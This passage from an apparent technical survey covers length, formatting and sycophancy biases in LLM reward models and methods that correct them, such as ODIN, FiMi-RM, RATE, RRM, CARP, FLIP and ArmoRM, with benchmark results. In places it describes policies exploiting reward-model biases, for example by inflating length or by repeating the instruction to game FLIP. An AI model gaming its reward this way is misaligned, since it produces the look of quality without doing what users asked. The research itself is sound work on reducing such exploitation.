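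$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}+|\rho(r,f(L))|,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second term pushes the scores away from the curve that $f$ found. The two networks take turns every eight steps, so that $f$ can follow the bias as it changes.

The fitted curve of reward against length rises almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and sometimes falls slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore keep lowering the score in a range where extra tokens no longer raise the reward.

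The results below are for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. The third and fourth columns describe the best of eight responses, and the win rate is adjusted for length. The last column gives accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of constraints that a program can check, after DPO training with each reward model's labels.

| Reward model | Accuracy when longer response won | Accuracy when shorter response won | Adjusted win rate | Tokens | IFEval |
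|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 148 | 17.4% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 144 | 16.6% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 115 | 18.6% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 125 | 19.0% |

FiMi-RM balanced the two kinds of pairs best, and overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%. Only the IFEval column measures adherence directly. FiMi-RM gained 1.6 points there over the plain reward model, or about nine of the benchmark's 541 prompts, and gained the same amount with another base model, Gemma2-9B. The gain is encouraging, but removing length from the score did not make these policies good at following constraints.

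### Removing a direction from the model's internal state

Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They collect its internal state $h$, a long list of numbers, at the last token of verbose correct answers and of concise correct answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that stands for verbosity. The method, a form of linear probing, then removes this direction from the internal state of every new response:

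$$h'=h-\alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

With $\alpha=1$ the component along $p$ disappears completely.

In the usual design, the score is a weighted sum of the internal state, $r=w^\top h$, plus a constant. Substituting $h'$ gives

$$r'=r-\alpha\,(w^\top p)(p^\top h).$$

So the method takes the model's estimate of the response's verbosity and subtracts a multiple of it from the score. The multiple, $w^\top p$, is the same for every prompt. It can be positive or negative, so the method can correct a model that either overrates or underrates verbosity.

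The correction carried over to data unlike the math problems. On RewardBench 2, the DeBERTa model's correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07, and average accuracy across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues also selected the best of 64 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt, using a direction computed from similar prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-adjusted win rate improved for four of the five models.

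The right correction strength varies. With $\alpha=1$, a correction aimed at stated confidence raised the correlation between one Skywork model's highest-scored confidence label and the answer's correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For another model, it lowered that correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, presumably because confidence carried useful information there. The method can remove the features that are easiest to name and count, but it failed for sycophancy because it couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with their correct ones or causing some other loss.

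### Did the correction work? Rewriting twice

All of this assumes that developers can tell how much a feature contributes to the score. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses may not isolate the effect of length, because long responses may also be better in other ways. Asking a language model to change only a response's length doesn't isolate it either, because the model changes other things too.

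Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting every response twice. If the original has the feature, the first rewrite removes it and the second puts it back. They then compare the two rewrites with each other and ignore the original. For responses that start with the feature, the estimated effect is the average of

$$R\big(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-R\big(x,\text{Re}(y,0)\big),$$

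where $\text{Re}(y,1)$ rewrites response $y$ to have the feature and $\text{Re}(y,0)$ rewrites it to lack it. Changes that the rewriting model makes in both directions cancel out.

One test of the method used a feature that should have no effect on the score, whether a movie review starts with a vowel. Typos were added only to the reviews that do. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The two rewrites differ in the first letter but not in the typos, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero.

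With this method, Reber and colleagues found that length affects several well-known reward models much less than simple averages suggest. They also compared FsfairX with OffsetBias, its corrected version, and found that the correction improved how the model handles length less than it first appeared. The correction may also have led the model to penalize complexity. These are poor results for a correction designed to remove bias, as is the increased preference for lists that Zhang and colleagues found in the same model.

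Rewriting twice assumes that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature. These assumptions are hard to meet for length, since a model may add useful detail when it lengthens a text and cut some when it shortens one. Still, the method exposes a weakness in other evidence. The 2023 comparison across length bins can't separate length from whatever else distinguishes long responses. The verbose answers to math problems had been through a rewrite that the concise and incorrect ones had not. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote twice and still found that reward models' rankings differed from people's on many pairs.

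### Where the pressure goes

Suppose a correction does remove the effect of length. Training still pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly, and other features may take over. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. (Lamparth and Fein also led the work on removing directions, so the criticism covers their own method.)

One way to classify a correction to a reward model is to compare two policies, one trained with the original model and one with the corrected version. The comparison checks whether the true reward, meaning what the developer wants, went up or down, and whether any other undesirable feature changed.

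| True reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A further category covers corrections whose outcome depends on which dataset the developer used to estimate the bias.

A simple case shows how one feature can move when a developer corrects another. Let the reward be a weighted sum of features with weights $g_i$, and let the features of the starting policy's responses follow a joint normal distribution with covariances $C_{ij}$. Under the training objective given earlier, with drift penalty $\beta$, setting the weight on length to zero changes the average of any other feature $j$ by

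$$\Delta_j=-\frac{g_{\text{length}}\,C_{j,\text{length}}}{\beta}$$

compared with training on the uncorrected reward. Take $g_{\text{length}}=\beta$ and measure features in standard deviations. If confident responses tend to be shorter, with a correlation of −0.3, the correction raises confidence by 0.3 standard deviations. If the correlation is zero, confidence stays where it was. The reward model's weight on confidence is the same in both cases. What differs is the policy.

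The main theorem of Lamparth and colleagues shows that scores computed on test data can't guarantee successful mitigation. They hold fixed the reward model, the correction, the true reward, the test data and $\beta$, and construct four starting policies. Training leads to successful mitigation from one, contaminated success from another, substitution from a third and overcorrection from the fourth. Every score computed on the test data, including accuracy at picking the better response and the correlation between score and length, is identical in all four cases because the test data don't depend on the policy. This would hold even if the benchmark had access to the true reward. The theorem doesn't show how often such scores mislead in practice.

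A companion theorem proves that testing the trained policies' responses is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This is of limited help because the theorem assumes that the tester knows the true reward and every spurious feature, and then applies the definitions in the table. The practical advice that follows is still sensible: running best-of-n selection or a short training run with the corrected reward model, using at least two starting policies, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together.

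Their main demonstration is the length-penalty experiment mentioned earlier. They subtracted $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens from the reward and trained a small Llama model four times at each of three values of $\lambda$ (0, 4 and 8). Between no penalty and the largest one, response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly.

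Accuracy fell sharply while confidence rose only slightly, and a policy penalized for length may also have left out steps that helped it reach the answer. The penalty was also crude, because the researchers chose its size without estimating how much the reward model overrated length. That model was one of the Skywork models that Fein and colleagues had tested. The experiment shows that a blunt penalty can do damage, but it is weaker evidence against methods that first measure the bias.

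Lamparth and colleagues retested two such methods on five reward models. One fits a smooth curve of score against length across many prompts and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, this reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n selection compares responses to the same prompt. Among those responses, the correlation became negative for all four newer models, and stronger than before for three of them. The method also lowered one model's accuracy on GSM8K by 3.6 points. ODIN and FiMi-RM also compute correlations over batches that mix prompts, so they could have the same problem. The other method, which removes a direction from the model's internal state, did better, with gains on four of the five models.

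None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with the evidence needed to rule out substitution. For twelve, trained policies reportedly improved, but too few other features were tracked to rule it out. For five, the true reward fell in at least one setting.

### Subtracting features without reading the prompt

A partial correction can still help with adherence. In the constructed example from the first section, following the instruction added 0.6 to the score and polish added 1.2, so the polished response that broke the instruction beat the plain one that followed it. If a developer removed 0.8 of the credit for polish, the remaining 0.4 would be less than the credit for following the instruction, and the responses would be ranked correctly. Removing only 0.5 would leave 0.7, which is still too much. Subtracting a few surface features works if they account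 for most of the unearned credit. The differences between models above suggest that developers have to check this for each reward model.

None of these corrections makes the model better at using the prompt, though. They treat a list the same way whether or not the user asked for one, so they can remove credit that a response earned by following the instruction. They also leave in place any generic quality that nobody measured, such as the style of a particular language model. To avoid listing features one by one, a developer has to target everything in the score that doesn't depend on the prompt, for instance by training on pairs that mix responses to different prompts.

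## The case for isolating what the prompt contributes

Reward models' biases toward length, lists and bold text may share one cause, a score that depends too little on the prompt. On this view, developers should find the part of the score that depends on the prompt and strengthen it. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) make this argument in causal terms in *RRM*. A preference can come from how well a response serves the prompt or from properties of the response alone, and developers can't explicitly control for properties that nobody has noticed.

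### Scores under the wrong prompt, or none

Mao and colleagues looked for this cause in QRM-Llama3-8B, a released reward model. They took pairs of responses from two of its training datasets and computed the reward gap within each pair, first with the original prompt and then with random prompts from the same data. The gaps under random prompts still centered on the original values, so the response that scored higher with its own prompt led by a similar amount, on average, with a random one.

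The experiment shows that little of the score gap between the two responses depended on the prompt. That gap is what matters when a system chooses among candidates for one prompt. But the model may still use the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt are usually both on topic. If a reward model gives 3 points for staying on topic, both responses lose those points under an unrelated prompt, and the gap stays the same.

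It is also unclear what the gap should be when neither response answers the question, since preferring the better-written one is not obviously a mistake. The drop in a single response's score would reveal the 3 points for topic. But pairwise training sets no common zero across prompts, as *Poolwise* also notes, so part of the drop could come from the prompts alone.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the prompt instead of replacing it. They studied reward models that estimate whether a solution to a math problem is correct, and measured how much the scores changed when they removed part of the input. Removing the question generally changed scores less than removing half of the solution's steps. Removing every step and leaving only the final answer changed scores the most.

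A small reward model also selected math solutions nearly as well without the question. A 7-billion-parameter language model averaged 64.4% on four math benchmarks. Using the reward model to choose the best of 16 solutions raised this to 66.5% with the question in the reward model's input and 66.1% without it.

A wrong question hurt the reward models' performance more than a missing one, though, so the models did use the question when they had it. On GSM8K, changing the numbers in the question had the largest effect. A worked solution usually repeats the quantities it needs, so deleting the question removes little information, whereas changing a number creates a contradiction. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' scores reflect consistency more than understanding of the problem. Their result may not apply to constraints, because a short explanation of inflation doesn't show that the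 user asked for two sentences.

### Splitting the reward gap

To measure the prompt's contribution, Mao and colleagues write the score as a sum:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=r_1(x,y)+r_2(y).$$

Here $r_1$ is the prompt-related reward and $r_2$ the prompt-free reward. The reward gap between two responses splits the same way, into $\Delta r_1(x,y_1,y_2)$ and $\Delta r_2(y_1,y_2)$. Mao and colleagues describe the prompt-free gap as the model's preference when the prompt is unknown, and the prompt-related gap as the extra preference information the prompt supplies.

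The sum alone doesn't determine the two parts, since any amount could move from one to the other. If $r_2$ is a response's average score over many prompts, a few extreme scores can distort it. Suppose one response scores 1,000,000 under one prompt in a thousand and 0 under the rest, while another scores 0 under that one prompt and 1 under the rest. The averages are 1,000 and about 1, yet the second response scores higher under 99.9% of prompts. Mao and colleagues therefore average the probabilities of preferring a response, which always lie between 0 and 1.

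The split must meet two requirements, both stated in terms of information. Each gap is treated as a biased coin that picks the first response with probability $\sigma(\text{gap})$. Another coin, which uses the full gap's probability averaged over prompts, represents the model's overall preference between the two responses. The coin for the prompt-related gap must carry no information about that overall preference. The coin for the prompt-free gap must share the same amount of information with the overall preference as with the preference under a specific prompt, so that it contains nothing specific to the prompt.

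A useless split can meet both conditions. If the prompt-related gap is always infinite and the prompt-free gap is always minus infinity, both coins land the same way every time and carry no information at all. Mao and colleagues rule this out by also requiring the prompt-related coin to be as unpredictable as possible. They prove that a split meets all the requirements if the prompt-free gap depends only on the responses and solves

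$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma\big(G(x)-\Delta r_2\big)\big]=\tfrac12 .$$

Here $G(x)$ is the full reward gap between the two responses under prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is a weighted average over prompts. Once the prompt-free gap is subtracted, the remaining gap should average to zero across prompts, favoring neither response.

The left side falls steadily as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so the equation has exactly one solution, which a program can find by binary search. At each step, the program tries the middle of the remaining range. If the average probability is above one half, the guess was too low and the program keeps the upper half; otherwise it keeps the lower half. With scores between −10 and 10, the gap lies between −20 and 20, and 12 steps narrow it to a range of about 0.01.

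The average also needs weights. Each prompt should count according to how likely it is, given the two responses. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(x\mid y_1,y_2)\propto P(x)\,P(y_1,y_2\mid x),$$

so the program samples prompts from the dataset and reweights each by the probability that it would produce these two responses. Developers can compute that probability if they have the language model that wrote the responses. Otherwise, Mao and colleagues give the real prompt a fixed weight $p$ and share the remainder equally among the other sampled prompts.

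### Reversing the instruction

The four-response example from the first section shows how the equation works. The polished response scores higher than the plain one under both instructions, but by different amounts. When only the plain response obeys, the plain response scores 1.0 and the polished one 1.6, a gap of −0.6. Reversing the instruction so that only the polished response obeys changes the scores to 0.4 and 2.2, a gap of −1.8.

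With equal weights on the two prompts, the equation is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(-0.6-\Delta r_2)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-1.8-\Delta r_2)=\tfrac12 .$$

Since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, the two values inside the sigmoids must be opposites, which gives $\Delta r_2=-1.2$. The remaining, prompt-related gaps are +0.6 under the original instruction and −0.6 under the reversed one. These values match the credits for polish and for following the instruction that we used to build the example.

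The split is this clean because the second prompt reverses the first and both have equal weight. If the real prompt has a weight of 0.8, the prompt-free gap becomes −0.83 and the prompt-related gap under the real prompt shrinks to +0.23. The split is also less clean if the second prompt is unrelated and neither response obeys it. The gap under that prompt is −1.2, so equal weighting gives a prompt-free gap of −0.9 and a prompt-related gap of only +0.3 under the real prompt.

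In the extreme case, all the weight falls on the real prompt, and the entire gap counts as prompt-free because no other prompt is available to show that the preference would change. Mao and colleagues call this a pessimistic estimate. The exact weights may often come close to this extreme, since a long response is vastly more probable under its own prompt than under a random one. The method would then simply favor pairs with a small or negative total gap, which are the pairs that are hard for the reward model.

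The additive form is also a simplification, so Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free part to decide which pairs to train on instead of using the prompt-related part as a score.

### Training first on pairs with small prompt-free gaps

A Bradley–Terry update increases the winner's total lead, but it doesn't determine whether the growth comes from the part that depends on the prompt or the part that doesn't. Suppose the plainer response won, even though the model scores it lower when the prompt is ignored. The update can then increase the total lead by giving the response more credit for serving the prompt, reducing the bias against plain responses, or both. If the winner already has a large lead without the prompt, the update may only strengthen the model's bias toward responses like it.

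At each step, the training program sorts the sampled pairs into a low and a high cluster by their prompt-free gaps and keeps a moving average of the boundary between them. It trains on the pairs below the boundary, including those with strongly negative gaps, and returns the others to the dataset, where they can be sampled again a limited number of times. The method needs no extra data or second reward model, but it has to score each pair under several prompts.

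Mao and colleagues first tried this on a part of SHP, a public preference dataset, that was deliberately biased so that the longer response won 80% of the time. They measured accuracy on RewardBench (the predecessor of RewardBench 2), where a model mostly chooses between two responses. A 1-billion-parameter reward model averaged 50.6% after ordinary training and 55.8% with the new order.

For a second test, Mao and colleagues copied each pair in half of the SHP data, swapped the winner and loser, and added a length request to the prompt. The new prompt asked for the shortest possible response if the longer one had originally won, and the longest possible response otherwise. In principle, these pairs should push a reward model to use the prompt. With ordinary training, however, adding them lowered accuracy from 52.0% to 46.4%, and the model came to prefer the responses that had originally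 lost. They explain that the added pairs are easier to learn because length alone decides them.

The method brought accuracy back to 51.6%, largely by prioritizing the original pairs. So it protected the model from a shortcut, but the test doesn't show whether the model learned to follow requests about length.

The main comparison trained reward models built on Llama-3-8B with 300,000 ordinary preference pairs. It included RRM, the method by Liu and colleagues.

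| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% | 50% | 67% | 78% | 72% |
| RRM | 95% | 56% | 75% | 82% | 77% |
| Small prompt-free gaps first | 96% | 59% | 81% | 89% | 82% |

Chat Hard is the most relevant column because most of it comes from the test set by Zeng and colleagues, which pairs correct responses with incorrect ones that look good. Accuracy there rose nine points to 59%, which is a substantial gain but still not far above guessing. When the training data was SHP, accuracy on Chat Hard rose from 39% to 46%, so the model still chose the wrong response more often than the right one.

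The new training order also improved best-of-32 selection. With reward models trained on SHP, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 44.7% with the new order, 41.1% with RRM and 35.8% with ordinary training. Mao and colleagues also simulated a reward model that multiplies the two parts instead of adding them. Most pairs won by the shorter response still had low estimated prompt-free gaps, which suggests that the training order may help even when the split is inaccurate.

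### RRM: responses borrowed from other prompts

RRM changes the training data directly. For each prompt, the program borrows the winning and losing responses from two other prompts, which makes six responses in total and 15 possible pairs:

- One is the original pair, which keeps its label.
- Eight match one of the prompt's own responses with a borrowed one. The prompt's own response always wins.
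- Six contain two borrowed responses and count as ties.

A response that wins under its own prompt loses when it is reused with a different prompt. Across the added pairs, length, formatting and every other property of the response alone should therefore appear about equally often among winners and losers, even if nobody has listed these properties in advance.

Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9b-it to read both responses and predict the winner. The added pairs raised its RewardBench accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. The difference was larger for policies trained with the two models, whose length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval were 33.5% with the original model and 52.5% with RRM. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used a similar idea, pairing two answers with an unrelated query and labeling them a tie.

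Liu and colleagues argue that the added pairs remove any causal influence of response-only properties on the label. But a reward model could fit every label and keep its preference for length. It would give a large bonus for being on topic, prefer the longer of two on-topic responses, and score all off-topic responses equally. The added pairs don't rule this out, because none compares two on-topic responses. The gain in length-adjusted win rate suggests that trained models don't fully behave this way.

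For small constraints, the labels can even favor the wrong response. RRM treats a losing response as acceptable for its own prompt, since a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. A five-paragraph explanation of inflation is therefore labeled better than all four borrowed responses, even when the user asked for two sentences. Only the original pair can teach the model that the explanation was too long.

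Mao and colleagues object that training on artificial mismatches can disturb real preferences. They use mismatched prompts only to measure the reward model, and train it on the original human-labeled pairs.

### CARP: reconstructing the prompt's embedding

If a response serves its prompt, it should contain clues about what the prompt asked. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, use this idea in a method called CARP. They collected four responses to each of 20,000 prompts. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal state as a long list of mostly inactive features, turns each response into a vector $u$. A linear decoder then tries to predict the prompt's embedding $x$, a list of numbers taken from inside Llama-3-8B. The error is

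$$s(u,x)=\lVert \hat L u+\hat b-x\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat L$ and $\hat b$ are the decoder's fitted parameters. A lower error indicates a closer match. The four responses share a prompt but differ in style, so the decoder should learn to rely on what they have in common.

To test this, GPT-4o mini rewrote 300 preferred responses to be longer or more sycophantic while keeping their factual content. The decoder had a lower error on the original than on the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. This fell to 79.3% when training used only one response per prompt, and quadrupling the number of prompts raised it only to 83.3%.

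The same decoder gave the preferred response a lower error than the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, about the rate of guessing. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the error provides something other than human preference labels. It also means the error is almost useless for judging which of two ordinary responses is better. On the math pairs the figure was 47%, though it was 93% for telling originals from rewrites.

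Lu and colleagues therefore use the error only to adjust the training loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)+k(s_c-s_r)\big).$$

If the chosen response matches the prompt more closely, $s_c-s_r$ is negative, and the reward model must give that response a larger lead to reach the same loss. With $k(s_c-s_r)=-1$, for example, the required lead is 1 point larger. The trained reward model doesn't need the decoder when it scores new responses.

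Refusals need an exception because a proper refusal of a harmful request contains little about the request and so looks off-topic, while a dangerous answer looks like a close match. When the chosen response's error exceeds the rejected response's error by more than a cut-off, training ignores both errors and uses the ordinary loss. This exception applied to about 7% of the pairs for the larger reward model, which was built on Gemma-2-9B.

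That model's overall RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, and its Chat Hard score from 63.4% to 68.9%. Safety fell slightly, from 89.7% to 88.2%. In the same comparison, RRM reached 85.9% overall but lost nearly nine points on safety. It had gained eight points on safety in the experiment by Mao and colleagues. Implementation may explain the difference, because Lu and colleagues had to adapt RRM's ties to a model that scores one response at a time.

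A further test compared long on-topic responses with long rewrites that drifted slightly off topic. The ordinary reward model chose the on-topic version 50% of the time, and CARP chose it 64.2% of the time. This is the most direct evidence that CARP makes the score depend more on the prompt, but the test covered only topic, and none of the rewrites broke a stated word limit or left out a required item. Lu and colleagues also warn that a false answer on the right topic may get a low error.

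### Backward inference: guessing the instruction

Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, reconstruct the prompt in words. Their method, FLIP, gives a language model only the response and asks it to infer the instruction that most plausibly led to it. The reward is the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction, measured by

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

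where $P$ is the share of words in the guess that also appear in the real instruction, and $R$ is the share of words in the real instruction that appear in the guess.

FLIP separates the prompt's contribution more strictly than the other methods. The response can affect the reward only through the guessed instruction, so polish doesn't change the reward unless it changes the guess. FLIP also needs no preference data, and a small language model can do the guessing.

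Wang and colleagues tested 13 language models with up to 8 billion parameters on four parts of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25% accuracy. They compared FLIP with three ways of asking the same models to judge responses directly.

| Category | FLIP | Best direct judging method |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 59.6% | 27.3% |
| Factuality | 27.9% | 20.0% |
| Math | 27.2% | 21.2% |
| Precise instructions | 23.3% | 18.0% |

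Nearly all of FLIP's advantage over guessing is on Focus, which tests whether a response is on topic and answers the user's general question. On precise instructions, none of the 13 models did better than chance. This is the clearest evidence that recovering the general request is different from checking its constraints.

The overlap measure helps explain why. If the instruction is "Explain inflation in two sentences," a short response might lead to the guess "Explain inflation briefly," which has an overlap score of 0.50. A long response might lead to "Explain inflation in detail," which scores 0.67 because it happens to share the word "in" with the instruction. The first guess correctly includes the need for brevity but gets the lower reward. A better similarity measure could fix this case, but many constraints leave no recognizable trace in the response. For example, a reader can't easily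 tell from an answer without commas that the user banned them.

FLIP did better as a reward for reinforcement learning. With FLIP rewards from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, a policy's accuracy on IFEval rose from 75.4% to 81.3%, compared with 78.0% when the same model judged responses directly. With a 4-billion-parameter model, FLIP's advantage almost disappeared, at 78.6% against 78.2% for direct judging. Training can evidently improve constraint following even when the reward can't reliably pick out the response that meets a constraint, possibly because responses closer to the general request also tend to meet more of its constraints.

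Wang and colleagues left out the safety category because FLIP would penalize correct refusals. A policy could also exploit FLIP by repeating the instruction in its response. In their tests, FLIP still outperformed direct judging when they inserted a paraphrase of the instruction into a wrong response, but they left specific defenses to future work.

### Prompt-related reward is broader than adherence

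Swapping in an unrelated prompt changes the topic and all the constraints at once. To see how much credit a reward model gives for meeting one constraint, a developer has to change that constraint and keep the rest of the prompt the same. Mao and colleagues did this for length when they built their reversed instructions. *RMGAP* (2026) does something similar for style, pairing each of four responses with a prompt that asks for that response's style.

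Even a small change to the prompt can affect the score for reasons unrelated to adherence. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored identical responses under prompts that differed only in a demographic detail. One Skywork reward model scored a response higher under the prompt that had produced it, by about 0.09 points when race changed and 0.15 when gender changed. This increase depends on the prompt and response together, so it counts as prompt-related reward even though the user's request was the same.

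The sycophancy described earlier also depends on the prompt, so strengthening everything that depends on the prompt could make both errors worse. Developers have to decide which changes to a prompt should change the score, and training on contrasting instructions is one way to teach a reward model that distinction.

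## The case for scoring each attribute separately

Splitting a score into prompt-free and prompt-related parts doesn't show which qualities either part measures. A developer who wants to reward following instructions, but not agreeing with a user's mistake, needs a finer breakdown. In attribute scoring, raters score each response on several named qualities, the reward model learns to predict each score, and the developer decides how much each one counts.

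*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024) gives an example of why separate scores are useful. If 40% of a response's score comes from its helpfulness and 60% from its length, a developer who can see this breakdown can set the weight on length to zero without changing the other weights.

### One output per scale

An attribute model replaces the usual single output with a separate one, or attribute head, for each of $K$ scales. From the network's internal state $h(x,y)$, head $k$ predicts the rating $a_k$ as

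$$\hat a_k(x,y)=w_k^\top h(x,y),$$

and training lowers the squared error $(\hat a_k-a_k)^2$, averaged over responses and scales. A weighted sum then gives the reward:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\,\hat a_k(x,y).$$

The weights $g_k$ can be the same for every prompt or vary with the prompt.

In the four-response example from the first section, a developer whose reward model has a separate head for each quality could swap the weights, giving 1.2 for following the instruction and 0.6 for polish. The plain response that follows the instruction would then score 1.2, and the polished one that doesn't would score 0.6, leaving out the 0.4 that all four responses share.

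Converting ratings into comparisons also loses information, because a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) adds that predicted ratings, unlike Bradley–Terry scores, can be compared across prompts.

### HelpSteer's five scales

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early dataset that scores each attribute separately. About 200 annotators in the United States rated some 37,000 responses on five attributes, each from 0 to 4. They rated each response on its own, so the work grew with the number of responses, not the number of possible pairs. HelpSteer2 kept the same five scales but used about 1,000 annotators, at least three per response, and stronger models to write the responses.

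The table gives each scale's correlation with helpfulness in both datasets. The last column shows how well annotators agreed in HelpSteer2, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa.

| Scale | What a high rating means | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Useful and in line with the request | – | – | 0.79 |
| Correctness | Accurate, and covers what the prompt requires | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
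| Coherence | Clear and consistent | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | Needs expertise to write | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | Long or detailed for what the prompt asked | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

In HelpSteer, the other four scales together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, and correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its correlation with helpfulness). Wang and colleagues take the four scales as a comprehensive account of what makes a response helpful, but the three besides correctness add only 0.3 percentage points. Correctness and helpfulness are also very close in HelpSteer2, where the difference between a response's two ratings has a standard deviation of only about 0.43 points.

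None of the five scales measures adherence separately. The annotation guidelines treat it mainly as part of helpfulness, whose top rating requires complete alignment with the spirit of the request. Adherence also affects correctness, because a response that attempts the wrong task gets the lowest correctness rating even if its statements are accurate.

One example given to annotators asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. A response that only copies the passage's first sentence gets 4 for coherence, 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness. The copied sentence is clear and accurate, so the two low ratings must reflect the failure to do the task. But a developer who sees only the low correctness score can't tell whether the response failed to do the task or made a factual error.

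The scales do give developers some control. Wang and colleagues trained a language model to write responses that match requested ratings. As they raised the requested verbosity, the average response grew from 422 to 1,125 characters.

HelpSteer2 combined the heads into one reward with fixed weights: 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence and zero for the other two. It used these weights because they best separated good from bad responses to RewardBench prompts. The weights are easy to inspect but reveal little about adherence, because helpfulness and correctness are so closely correlated that shifting weight from one to the other would rarely change which response scores higher.

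### ArmoRM: weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights also can't adapt to the prompt. Safety should count heavily when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer and hardly at all when it is an algebra problem. Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM to handle this. It predicts ratings on 19 scales drawn from eight datasets. Two of the scales, one general and one for code, measure instruction following, so ArmoRM comes closer than HelpSteer to measuring adherence directly. Language models supplied the ratings for both scales.

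Training has three steps. The researchers took a finished single-score reward model based on Llama-3 8B, froze it, and fitted the 19 heads to its internal state. They then corrected each head for verbosity. Finally, they trained a small network, called a gate, that reads the prompt and returns 19 weights, none of them negative, that sum to 1. The reward is

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\,\big(\hat a_k(x,y)-\lambda_k\,\hat a_{\text{verb}}(x,y)\big),$$

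where $\hat a_{\text{verb}}$ is the predicted verbosity. The correction is necessary because most of the scales correlate strongly with verbosity, and weights that can't be negative can't subtract it. The researchers set each $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity on the UltraFeedback dataset. Like the corrections for length described earlier, this subtracts the same multiple whether or not the prompt called for detail.

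ArmoRM scored 89.0% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for the single-score model it started from. On Chat Hard, where many wrong answers look good, it rose from 65.1% to 76.8%. But ArmoRM also learned from hundreds of thousands of extra ratings and comparisons, so this large gain can't be attributed entirely to scoring attributes separately.

The gate learned how much weight to give each scale for each prompt from pairs of responses, using the Bradley–Terry loss on the combined reward, without human ratings of what those weights should be. If the preferred responses tend to both follow instructions better and be more polished, the gate can conflate the two qualities again, which the separate heads were meant to prevent. A developer can at least inspect the weights and override them, which isn't possible with an ordinary reward model.

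Inspection has to happen prompt by prompt, though. Many analyses depend on finding a single direction in a model's internal state that raises the score, but ArmoRM's gate changes that direction with every prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, treats ArmoRM as a hard case for this reason.

None of ArmoRM's nineteen scales measures formatting, and its correction covers only verbosity. These gaps may help explain the strong preference for bold text described earlier.

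### Can raters tell the attributes apart?

A head trained on squared error learns to predict the average rating raters would give a response. If polish raises their ratings of adherence, a perfectly trained adherence head will reward polish too.

In the example with swapped weights, suppose polish influences the adherence ratings, so that raters give full marks to the plain response that obeys and half marks to the polished one that doesn't. The polished response then gets $1.2\times 0.5=0.6$ from the adherence head and another 0.6 from the polish head, which ties it with the plain response at 1.2. If polish raises its adherence rating any further, it ranks first. Setting the weight on polish to zero removes the 0.6 from the polish head, but the response keeps the 0.6 that its polish added to the adherence score.

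Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on whether such leakage happens. In the data they studied, up to four of 21 language models answered the same opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer. After the conversation, the participant rated the best answer on seven attributes, such as whether it was factual and informative, or helpful and relevant. The researchers measured twelve features of each text and tested which predicted the attribute ratings. They compared each chosen answer with its alternatives, and each participant's ratings only with that participant's other ratings.

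In the table, a coefficient of 0.09 means that a feature value one standard deviation higher went with a rating 0.09 standard deviations higher, with the other features held constant.

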